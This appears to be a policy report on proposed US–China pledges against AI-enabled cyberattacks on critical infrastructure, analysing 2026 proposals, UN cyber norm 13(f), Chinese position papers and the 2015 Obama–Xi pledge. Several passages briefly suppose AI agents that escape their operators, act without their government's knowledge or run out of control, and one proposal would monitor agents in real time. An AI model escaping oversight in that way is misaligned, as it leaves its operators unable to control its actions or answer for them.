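# Mutual US–China limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks against critical infrastructure

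## What would Washington and Beijing promise each other, and who has proposed it?

The United States and China could each promise not to use artificial intelligence (AI) to hack and shut down the other's power grids, water systems, banks or nuclear systems. As of early December 2026, they have not done so. Their two autumn summits produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither measure limits what one side's hackers may do to the other's infrastructure.

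A restraint pledge is a promise by two governments not to carry out a stated class of cyber operation. The idea predates today's AI. In 2015 Washington and Beijing were discussing a peacetime promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure (the systems whose failure would endanger the public), according to a New York Times report relayed in The Verge's *US and China reportedly working on an arms accord*. RAND, a US research institute, studied a possible bargain in 2016. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) paper urged both countries to show self-restraint and to discuss rules against hitting specific targets. It cited Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear facilities, as the kind of operation such rules might prohibit.

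Interest revived in spring 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic, a US AI company, announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls that announcement the turning point for US–China talks on AI risk. Most of the proposals below date from the five months after the announcement.

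### What can happen to a water utility

The proposals differ mainly in which intrusions they cover, and a city water utility can illustrate the differences. The utility has an office network that holds customer records, emails and engineering drawings. It also has operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, which open valves, run pumps and meter out chlorine. The American Security Project, a think tank, describes the operational technology behind American water and energy as extremely vulnerable to state-sponsored hackers.

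An intruder who copies drawings from a water utility's office network and leaves has committed cyber espionage, since information was taken but the water keeps flowing. If the intruder instead stops the pumps or wipes the customer records, that is a cyberattack, because a system or its data no longer works as it did. The law makes roughly the same distinction. Legal experts cited by interface, a European policy institute, say customary international law does not prohibit espionage as such, although the way a particular spying operation is carried out can break the law.

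Now suppose the intruder gets into the pump controls and only installs an implant, a small program that will let him back in. If he does this so that his government could cut off the water in some future crisis, he is pre-positioning. He has not attacked, because he has disrupted nothing, and he has hardly spied, because pump controls contain little that an intelligence service wants to read. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* contrasts two Chinese campaigns along these lines. The group known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone networks to gather intelligence, while Volt Typhoon, a campaign by military hackers, showed an ability to sabotage.

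An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which AI systems find the flaws, write the tools or carry out the steps. A pledge limited to such attacks would not cover espionage. It would therefore not have forbidden the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which people often cite as a reason for new rules. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code software to run 80 to 90 percent of that spying campaign against about thirty targets, and breached roughly four of them (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*).

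### The proposals of 2026

Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), come closest to proposing a full restraint pledge. According to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*, their article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* treats autonomous AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step orders, as a new kind of security threat that existing legal frameworks were not designed for. One of their remedies, according to the summary in Lara Translate's *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, is a US–China agreement to ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure. Read literally, such a ban would still let a military officer black out a city with AI-written tools, as long as the officer gave the order. Rosen and Kraprayoon may intend this, since they worry partly that agents could act without their own government's knowledge.

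*Before parity*, an essay in China Books Review written in the weeks after the Mythos announcement, proposes a broader promise. The United States would restate its red lines against Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure and commit to refrain from the same. The essay also proposes a new element, a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a model crossed a defined threshold of capability above the current state of the art, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before anyone exploited the lead. China would owe the same restraint if one of its models pulled ahead. The essay doesn't specify the threshold or the length of the period, which would determine how much each side gave up.

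The same essay suggests an inducement for Beijing, under which Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos, up to a cap, to test the code of selected systemically important Chinese firms. That offer has since become harder to make. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, and quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo calling the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

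Elizabeth Vish draws the line earlier in an intrusion. In *Cyber Redlines and China* (2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, she argues that Washington should no longer tolerate Chinese access to systems that have no espionage value and could serve only to harm civilians. "Mere presence is enough," she writes, so nobody would have to prove what an intruder in a utility's pump controls meant to do. The rule would not cover telephone networks, because spies can use them to listen to conversations. However, Vish proposes an American warning backed by penalties and does not ask American hackers to promise the same restraint. To become a mutual pledge, her rule would also have to apply to US operations in Chinese utilities.

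Chinese proposals tend to define the forbidden act less precisely and say more about how the two governments would communicate. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A negative list rules out only the activities on it, so the two sides could begin with one or two entries and add more later. She also suggests that each government name emergency contact points, because one side could mistake the actions of the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

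Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants guardrails with a limited scope. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the subjects she considers suitable include cyberattacks, the protection of critical infrastructure and AI-related red lines in nuclear command. She says the exchange has to be reciprocal, and that China would not accept a place inside rules that Washington had written alone. She also says security should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Her conditions matter for the American proposals because a red line that Washington announces and then enforces with sanctions is close to what she says China would refuse.

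Craig Mundie, a former chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft, has proposed a joint framework for monitoring AI agents in real time and heading off attacks, according to a Nikkei report relayed in TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The reported version would not oblige either government to refrain from anything. Mundie made the proposal on his own behalf, but he is well placed to do so because he co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI. The Reuters reporter Laurie Chen describes him as a go-between who has sounded out Chinese counterparts on American ideas.

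| Proposal | Would forbid | Would still permit | Would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and Kraprayoon, as summarised by Lara Translate | Autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure | Attacks that people direct, on a literal reading | A US–China agreement |
| *Before parity*, from China Books Review | Targeting of civilian infrastructure by either side | Espionage against other targets; US export controls | A catch-up period after a large jump in AI capability |
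| Vish | Chinese presence in utility systems with no espionage value | Spying on systems that hold intelligence | Swift US penalties for violations |
| Xiao | Acts on a voluntary list | Anything off the list | Agreed categories of infrastructure; contact points |
| Cai, in AI Safety in China | Acts still to be negotiated | Open-source models, cloud services, research exchange | Reciprocal reporting of incidents and sharing of test methods |
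| Mundie, in TNW | No named act | State operations, as far as the reports go | Joint real-time monitoring of AI agents |

### Restraint by governments, and cooperation against everyone else

Cooperation on AI-enabled cyberattacks can mean that each government limits its own military and intelligence services, or that the two governments work together against criminals, terrorists and AI agents that have escaped their operators. If a ransomware gang used an AI agent to lock the water utility's pumps, Washington and Beijing could share evidence and warn other utilities without either giving up a weapon. They could do this in good faith for years while Chinese military implants stayed in the same plant.

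Nearly all official talk concerns cooperation of the second kind. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the coming talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", as AI Safety in China reported. By September, the American idea was for AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to stop AI-linked attacks from spreading, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. In that month's White House and State Council statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments agreed only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the incident channel.

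Unofficial dialogues have mostly covered the same subjects. Track II talks involve scholars and former officials, while Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials. The longest-running Track II dialogue on AI and national security, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, has met since October 2019. Members of both delegations wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. An adviser to the George H. W. Bush Foundation for US–China Relations told China Daily that the two sides should set up emergency channels for AI-enabled attacks on critical systems and share information on threats to hospitals and power grids.

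Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* contains the most developed plan for such a channel. It proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident, and review incidents afterwards. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries meet about safety at sea. A government could use the body to complain about an implant in a water plant, but the plan would not prohibit such implants.

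Xiao places her negative lists under misuse by non-state actors, which she considers the most promising area for early agreement. Both countries already treat private hacking of a power station as a crime, so a list that bound only criminals would add little. The lists would matter only if governments also agreed not to attack the listed targets themselves. Perhaps Xiao chose the heading because it lets officials discuss protected infrastructure without first admitting what they have done to it, or she may mean the lists to cover only non-state actors. A negotiator would need to settle which she means before drafting a list.

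Triolo thinks the dialogue could become a crisis-management mechanism in which the governments define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, among other things. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report his view, say this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

### The case against negotiating, and the replies

Critics and supporters of talks largely agree about what went wrong last time but disagree about what follows from it. At the first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls on chips. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used the earlier meetings mainly to gather information about the United States.

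Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, concludes that Beijing will not bargain in good faith while it believes it can catch up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recommends a dialogue limited to safety and much tighter export controls. He estimates that the controls could extend the American lead in AI from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then have its own reasons to want limits on American AI, and would fear that Washington could detect and punish cheating. In 2024 the two countries agreed that only a human would decide to use nuclear weapons, but McGuire thinks this is probably "a class of one" because he sees no other military capability in which either country would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

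Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, reject AI arms control altogether. They say Beijing favours arms control because it "intends to cheat", expecting American courts to hold American firms to the rules while the Communist Party ignores them at home. They also think verification is nearly impossible. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would have nothing to count.

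Both papers are mainly about limits on AI itself, meaning models and chips, so part of their case is weaker against a pledge of restraint. Checking a promise not to shut down a water plant does not require counting chips, and an outage would be easy to notice. It is much harder to detect an intruder who has gained access without disrupting anything, or to identify who the intruder is. Dodge and Hochberg's charge of bad faith applies almost unchanged to a cyber pledge. So does McGuire's "class of one" argument, since AI-enabled hacking is the sort of advantage he expects both militaries to keep.

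Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment supports talks, though he agrees that Geneva failed and that Washington should reject any trade of chips for safety promises. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that China now takes extreme risks more seriously. He points to the Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for these risks, whose results an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his company's. Singer suggests a narrow conversation about testing models, which falls well short of a promise not to attack power grids.

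The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that talks need mutual self-interest but not trust. Beijing has a selfish reason to engage, because a runaway AI system that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. That is persuasive for accidents, which neither government wants. But to limit deliberate attacks, each government would have to value the safety of its own grid more than the ability to threaten the other's, and a shared fear of runaway AI does not establish that.

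*Before parity* concedes most of the sceptics' premise. It ties any deeper engagement to measurable changes in Chinese cyber behaviour, and it predicts no credible talks on governance and control until China has comparable AI. McGuire wants to widen the American lead so that China will negotiate. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue, so she sees the pressure McGuire considers necessary as one of the obstacles to progress. No evidence yet settles which of them is right about Beijing's incentives.

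MacCarthy and Schonander object on different grounds. They want technical experts from the two countries to exchange practices regularly, without bargaining or even trying to agree on shared norms. They read the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as two separate decisions, since each government already thought human control wise and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A cyber pledge could take the same form, with each president stating his own country's policy on the same day. But the nuclear statement described what both sides were already willing to do. If Volt Typhoon is in American water plants, as Vish maintains, a matching statement on infrastructure would require China to change its conduct.

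Vish proposes penalising that conduct, for example by enforcing the ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour more strictly or by intercepting sanctioned oil bound for China. She admits that Washington has a poor record of penalising such conduct. In 2021 President Biden threatened Russia with countermeasures if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs, but the war in Ukraine then absorbed the government's attention, and by 2023 the attacks had surged again. In December 2025 the White House backed away from sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign against critical infrastructure, reportedly to protect a trade truce, according to Just Security's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* (2025).

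## What have both countries already accepted at the UN, and how does China read it?

The United States and China have already accepted, on paper, something close to a restraint pledge. In June 2015, experts from twenty governments, including Michele Markoff of the US State Department and Wu Haitao of China's foreign ministry, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. Negotiators of a new pledge would probably start from that norm, though it has large gaps.

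The experts met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and reached consensus. Their norms are listed as (a) to (k) in paragraph 13 of the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). According to *The 2015 GGE Report* by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, American negotiators won the infrastructure norm, a norm on answering requests for help, and protection for computer emergency response teams. The group only "noted" a rival code of conduct from China, Russia and four Central Asian states. Presidents Obama and Xi welcomed the experts' report at their summit in September 2015. In December the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states to be guided by the report, which the UN draft of the resolution also welcomed.

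### The infrastructure norm, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 13(f) asks a state not to carry out or "knowingly support" cyber activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" the services it provides to the public. The norm covers only activity that is also contrary to the state's "obligations under international law".

The legal qualifier narrows the norm most. On a literal reading, a state breaks 13(f) only when it is already breaking international law. Paragraph 10 supports this reading, stating that norms do not seek to prohibit action "otherwise consistent with international law". The summary at the front of the same report omits the qualifier and simply recommends against damaging infrastructure, so a diplomat who quotes it is claiming more than the experts agreed.

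An exchange at the UN in July 2026 showed how much depends on those words. Iran's delegate said that the United States and Israel had launched more than a hundred cyberattacks a day on Iranian infrastructure during the fighting that February, hitting banks, telephone networks and fuel distribution. The UN's automatic transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), records the replies. Israel's delegate said his country's operations had complied with international law, including the law of armed conflict. The American delegate did not discuss legality, and told Iran's delegate that he was "glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing". Norm 13(f) did not forbid the attacks if they were lawful acts of war, but they breached it if the war itself was illegal, as Iran maintains, and the norm includes no way to decide between the two.

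Governments disagree about which cyber operations are illegal outside war. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that state practice did not support a general legal ban on entering another country's networks without consent. China's foreign ministry has taken nearly the opposite position. The two governments have therefore accepted the same sentence but disagree about what it prohibits.

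The experts also did not make clear whether "intentionally" applies only to "damages" or also to "otherwise impairs". Suppose an intruder copying files from the water utility's control network accidentally crashes a server and the pumps stop. He has impaired a public service without meaning to. The government behind the operation would argue that "intentionally" applies to both, so the norm does not cover the accident.

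Pre-positioning is a bigger problem. An idle implant in a city's pump controls has damaged nothing, so the government that installed it has not breached the plain wording of 13(f), even if it did so only to shut off the pumps in a war.

Some governments read the norms more broadly and do not limit their complaints to attacks that succeed. Britain told the July meeting that Russian intelligence had tried to attack Poland's energy system. The attempt failed, but it could have cut power to as many as 500,000 people in winter. Germany said that a series of Russian operations, some with the potential to damage electricity networks or dams catastrophically, contravened the UN framework. But an attempted blackout is still easier to condemn under 13(f) than a dormant implant, because the attacker has shown his intent. Singapore's delegate described intruders who "preposition themselves for future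 disruptive activities" as a threat, but did not call them a breach of the norm.

A lawyer could also cite norm (i), which says states should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions", but that phrase fits a back door built into a product better than one an intruder adds later. The UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as force, so an implant that a government deliberately let its rival discover might count as a threat. Most intruders hide their implants, though, and it is hard to call an implant a threat if the target doesn't know about it.

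The words "knowingly support" extend the norm to hackers outside government. A ministry that pays a contractor to disable a power station breaches it, and the experts wrote separately that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts. But "knowingly" is hard to apply, because a government can arrange not to know exactly what its contractors do with their access. The EU told the July meeting that Russian security services hire private firms to develop malware and research software flaws while keeping enough distance to deny responsibility.

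### Help, self-protection and the emergency teams

Other norms also cover infrastructure. Under (g), each state should protect its own systems, so the framework has never relied on restraint alone. Under (h), a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to stop malicious activity coming from its own territory. If hackers in Shanghai were attacking an Ohio water plant, Washington could ask Beijing to act. Beijing could refuse by arguing that the request wasn't "appropriate" or by pointing to the norm's reference to sovereignty.

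States have since built a directory of contact points for such requests. At the July session, Russia complained that its accusers had bypassed the directory, and France and Germany replied that they had gone through the proper channels.

Norm (k) protects emergency response teams, the specialists who repair networks after an attack. States should not try to harm these teams' systems or use the teams for malicious activity. The norm resembles the protection of medics in war, who may not be shot at or take part in the fighting.

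Norm (k) is also drafted more tightly than the infrastructure norm, (f). It omits the phrase about obligations under international law and refers to activity "to harm" a team's systems, which emphasizes purpose. An implant placed in a response team's network to stop the team from working during a crisis would arguably breach (k) as soon as it was installed, while the same implant in a water plant would not clearly breach (f). The same twenty experts wrote both norms, so the looser wording for infrastructure was probably deliberate.

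### From an expert report to a permanent forum

The next expert group ended in 2017 without a report, largely because its members disagreed about self-defence and the law of war. UN members then set up two groups in parallel, a new expert group, which Washington favoured, and an open-ended working group, which Moscow had proposed and any state could join. Both produced consensus reports in 2021. The expert group included the United States and China. Its report, UN (2021), added guidance on how to apply each of the 2015 norms and confirmed that every state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical. It did not change the wording of 13(f).

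A second working group ran from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The General Assembly then endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Paul Meyer, an adviser at the peace organisation ICT4Peace, writes in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that the main result was states' first agreement on a permanent UN body for the subject, after years in which technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced the work on norms. The new body is called the Global Mechanism for short.

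Delegates could not agree on an agenda at the body's organisational session in March 2026. Global Partners Digital (2026), an advocacy group, worried that states would treat consensus as a requirement for unanimity and that the body would stall as its predecessor often had. The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, got the agenda through on the first morning of the July plenary. Delegates then argued about which outside organisations could attend, according to the UN transcript. Governments had blocked 50 of the 92 that applied, by the Dutch delegate's count, and Russia made 43 of the objections.

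China's delegate spent much of his time on procedure. Much of the detailed work falls to two "dedicated thematic groups", due to meet from 7 to 11 December, and several delegations wanted the first to begin with critical infrastructure. The Chinese delegate objected to the chair choosing topics by how popular they seemed, which he said would turn consensus into a kind of voting. He said either everyone should agree on the topics or each country should be free to raise what it liked. According to the UN transcript, he also said that an informal meeting "is not a blank check", and that López had just appointed facilitators without consensus, which nobody had done in two or three decades of UN cyber talks. He did not oppose discussing infrastructure, but under his rules any single government, including his own, could keep it from becoming the group's agreed priority.

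The American delegate was blunter and spoke mostly about other countries' conduct. He said the body should carry out the eleven norms and not become "a vehicle for new legally binding agreements", which he called impossible while some members were attacking others. He promised that any country using cyber means to hurt others would face "a heavy price". He didn't name China, and the governments he thanked for exposing malicious acts had mostly been talking about Russia.

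He also paraphrased the infrastructure norm, saying that states should not conduct or support malicious activity "targeting" critical infrastructure. The norm itself says "damages", which describes an implant much less well than "targeting" does, and he left out its reference to international law. Delegates simplify in speeches, and he may have meant nothing by the changes. But he also told the meeting to stop "searching for gaps that do not exist". If no gap exists, American officials must think the norm already covers pre-positioning, and it would then cover American implants in Chinese networks too.

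Most delegations that spoke on threats mentioned AI, though the United States did not in its statement. France said AI had made attacks faster and easier to scale without yet changing their nature, whereas Singapore said it was "fundamentally changing cyber operations". Türkiye suggested voluntary norms for developing and deploying the most capable models. Switzerland saw no need for them, because the existing norms "were not created for any particular technology" and were broad enough. Estonia said negotiations on AI rules belonged in other forums. None of these statements addressed whether two particular governments should promise each other restraint.

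### What China's own documents say

China's diplomats base their position on cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state governs the networks, data and online activity on its territory and that other states should not interfere. China Daily lists it first among four principles for internet governance that Beijing proposed in December 2015. A government can invoke it both to protect a power station from sabotage and to protect itself from unwelcome speech, two aims that Western governments try to keep separate.

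Both aims were already in the draft code of conduct that China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan circulated at the UN in 2011. States that joined would have promised not to use information technology for hostile acts or to spread "information weapons", and to cooperate against information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism. In January 2015 the sponsors, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, revised the draft. They dropped the reference to information weapons and added a promise not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their stability. Western governments feared that a foreign website about Tibet could count as interference. The 2015 experts noted this code but did not adopt it.

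A Chinese position paper of October 2021 again asked states not to undermine each other's "political, economic and social stability". The paper appears in CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, a collection by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. An American negotiator could expect to see the same phrase in any Chinese draft of a bilateral pledge, and would almost certainly strike it out.

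The Chinese foreign ministry's 2017 *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* described peace and security in cyberspace as a shared responsibility and warned against militarising it. The strategy also said China would speed up building its own cyber force. In September 2020, Foreign Minister Wang Yi launched the Global Initiative on Data Security, partly in answer to an American campaign against Chinese technology companies. One clause called on states to oppose activities that impair or steal important data belonging to other states' critical infrastructure.

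The word "steal" extends that clause beyond 13(f). Telephone networks are critical infrastructure by most definitions, including China's, so the Salt Typhoon spying on American phone companies would violate the clause if, as Washington says, Chinese intelligence was behind it. Much of the US National Security Agency's work would violate it too.

China's legal claim about sovereignty goes further. In a December 2021 paper, the ministry called sovereignty in cyberspace a binding rule whose violation is a wrongful act. Its examples include "unauthorized penetration" of another state's networks, "causing disruption or damage" to infrastructure or undermining the state's exclusive rights. The English text is unclear on whether penetration is wrongful by itself or only when it has one of those effects. If penetration alone is enough, China's position makes pre-positioning illegal, along with nearly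 all hacking for espionage, whether by Chinese or American agencies. The ministry seems unlikely to have intended that, and more likely wanted the broadest available ground for complaining about American operations.

The newest statement is *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued during the July 2026 plenary. It declares that "No country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means" and names energy, transport, water, finance, public services, e-government and the defence industry. The sentence uses "shall" where the UN norm uses "should", and has no exception for lawful acts. On its face, it would rule out sabotage even in wartime. However, "sabotage", like "damages" in the UN norm, does not clearly cover an implant that has done nothing yet. The Pentagon would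 also be reluctant to put Chinese arms factories off limits.

Elsewhere the paper says that "the taboo on cyber warfare has been openly broken", without saying by whom. It warns that AI is lowering the threshold for attacks and calls for a global system for testing the risks of large AI models. In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), the ministry presented "digital sovereignty" as the paper's new principle. Under it, every country may choose its own AI technologies and suppliers, and nobody may force it to take sides. The principle is fairly clearly aimed at American pressure on third countries over Chinese technology. It also fits Cai Cuihong's condition that a security dialogue must not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI.

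### The quarrel over self-defence and the law of war

China has said since at least 2021 that the world needs new legal instruments for cyberspace. The United States and its allies answer that existing law applies and that states should obey it. A narrower dispute about two bodies of law, ongoing since the 2015 report, underlies this disagreement.

The Charter forbids states to use force but lets them defend themselves against an armed attack. If a cyberattack can count as an armed attack, the victim may lawfully respond with missiles. A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict, governs how people fight once a war has begun and requires them, for example, to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. The experts in 2015 could not agree to name either self-defence or the law of armed conflict. They mentioned an "inherent right" to take measures recognised in the Charter, which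 readers familiar with Article 51 would understand as self-defence. They also listed humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without saying that these are principles of the law of armed conflict.

In its October 2021 paper, China asks states to handle self-defence and the law of war "with prudence", to avoid escalation or turning cyberspace into a new battlefield. On self-defence, its worry is that the victim judges for itself whether an attack was grave enough and who was behind it, and may be wrong. The country with the strongest conventional forces also gains most from a right to answer a cyberattack with military force. Cuba, which led the public resistance in 2017, raised a similar worry at the July 2026 meeting when it listed among the threats doctrines that treat force as a legitimate response to a cyberattack. On the law of war, China is concerned that rules for fighting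 in cyberspace would make such fighting look normal.

Markoff replied in 2017 that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without constraint. There is also a legal objection to China's position, since China accepts that the Charter's ban on force applies online. The right of self-defence is the exception to that ban in the same treaty, so it is difficult to accept the ban and reject the right. The 2015 group, which included Wu, had recalled that the Charter applies "in its entirety".

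Defenders of the law of war say that it protects hospitals and waterworks once a war has begun and does not authorise anyone to start one. The 2021 expert group, including its Chinese expert, agreed by consensus that a reference to humanitarian law neither legitimises nor encourages conflict. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross pressed the July 2026 plenary for a shared understanding of how the law protects civilians, infrastructure and civilian data.

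The Western case seems strong on the law of war and weaker on self-defence. Refusing to discuss wartime limits does not help a Chinese city that loses power. But a right of armed response does widen the range of lawful violence, and in a confrontation between nuclear powers Beijing has reason to be nervous about who gets to invoke it. France's delegate was more critical in July, saying he regretted that the countries promoting an alternative treaty were also the first to violate the UN Charter.

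### What a bilateral pledge would add

The US and China would gain little by copying 13(f) into a joint statement, because they disagree about the international law it refers to. A useful pledge would leave out that reference and describe the forbidden act directly, as the UN experts did when they protected emergency response teams. It would also need to address access, perhaps by adopting Elizabeth Vish's rule against any presence in systems with no espionage value. That rule would prohibit the implant in the pump controls, which neither the UN norm nor China's ban on "sabotage" clearly covers.

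A bilateral pledge would also give Washington and Beijing a specific government to complain to if the promise were broken. Under a UN norm, every state owes the same duty to every other, so no single government is the obvious one to complain to, and a body that works by consensus will never find that one of its major members has broken a rule. Breaking a bilateral pledge would also put at risk whatever else the two countries were negotiating.

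A pledge of this kind would probably remain a non-binding political commitment. China has asked for binding instruments at the UN and objected to "small-circle governance" in its July paper. But it accepted a non-binding bilateral commitment in 2015 and could do so again. The United States has ruled out a binding UN agreement and would find it easier to sign a statement than to get a treaty through the Senate.

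A carelessly drafted pledge could leave both countries with weaker commitments than they have now. The UN norm applies whatever tools the attacker uses, and its text does not limit it to peacetime. If the new pledge covered only AI-enabled attacks, or only peacetime, either government could later argue that both had agreed to tolerate other attacks. One extra sentence would address this by saying that the pledge adds to the 2015 norms and replaces none of them.

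## What did the 2015 Obama–Xi pledge achieve, and how did it erode?

American and Chinese officials may already have tried to negotiate an infrastructure pledge in the weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2015. The New York Times reporter David Sanger (2015), in *US and China seek arms deal for cyberspace*, described talks on a promise that neither country would be the first to use cyberattacks to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The promise could have protected power stations, banks, mobile phone networks and hospitals. One official warned Sanger that the presidents might offer only a "generic embrace" of the UN experts' report. They went no further than that on infrastructure, and their pledge covered the theft of trade secrets instead.

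Officials gave different accounts of the infrastructure talks. Asked about them on a press call three days before the summit, the aide Ben Rhodes said the two sides had held "very focused discussions" but had not reached an arms control agreement, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Conference Call by Ben Rhodes* (2015). After the summit, Chris Painter, the State Department's cyber coordinator, said reports of negotiations on a cyberarms accord were "never true", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *State Department Cyber Coordinator*. Painter objected to controls on weapons because the same code can serve an attacker, a researcher or a defender. A promise not to attack certain targets would not control weapons, so he and Sanger's sources may have been talking about different things.

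The reported promise would also not have restricted implants. Sanger wrote that American operators would worry about any rule against placing implants in foreign systems in peacetime, and a former White House official told him to watch for rules that barred "preparing the battlefield". China had the same interest in avoiding such a rule. The security consultant Jonathan Pollet said in Defense One's *White House* (2015) that Chinese hackers were already mapping the American power grid's networks, partly to be ready for a war. James Lewis of CSIS thought the promise would be merely symbolic, because neither country intended to attack the other's infrastructure in peacetime.

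### What the two presidents promised

In September 2015, Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". This wording comes from the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the usual English text of the pledge. The two sides also set up a dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline. They issued no joint statement, in line with a practice dating from 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

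The pledge's phrase "knowingly support" excludes theft by hackers whom the government neither directs nor knowingly helps. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion Chinese people, and Obama said he completely understood. This caveat was reasonable, but it gave Beijing an answer to almost any complaint. An American company had to show that the hackers were Chinese, that a government agency backed them and that the agency knew what they were taking.

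The phrase "with the intent of" limits the pledge to theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage, so it excludes spying for national security, even when the victim is a private company. The pledge would not have forbidden the theft of 22 million people's records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, which Washington had traced to China earlier in 2015. It would not clearly cover theft from a defence contractor either. If the Chinese government stole pump designs from a water utility, it would breach the pledge if the designs were meant for a Chinese pump maker, but not if they were meant for its army. The pledge also did not cover placing an implant in the pump controls, because that involves no theft.

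Xi's statements were broader than the pledge. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he promised not to engage in "online theft of intellectual properties" and left out the clause about intent. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) reports that he had said in Seattle three days earlier that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form". Rollins and colleagues thought China had accepted, apparently for the first time, the American distinction between spying for security and spying for business.

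Washington gave up very little by making the promise, because the United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies. Martin Libicki of RAND argued that Beijing gave up little too, since China had always denied doing so. But the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the American request for a public commitment from Xi nearly wrecked the talks, because after those denials a promise to stop sounded like a confession.

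### Why Beijing agreed

American pressure on China had built for more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, with hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. It was the first time they had charged agents of a foreign state with this kind of hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of people and companies who profited from cyber theft. By late August, newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use the order against China, which would have spoiled Xi's first state visit.

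Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington to settle the matter. The night before he was due to fly home, about two dozen officials and interpreters worked in a hotel until three in the morning. They reached an agreement, and the American side said privately that it would not pursue sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times. In public, Obama said he could still apply sanctions "either retrospectively or prospectively".

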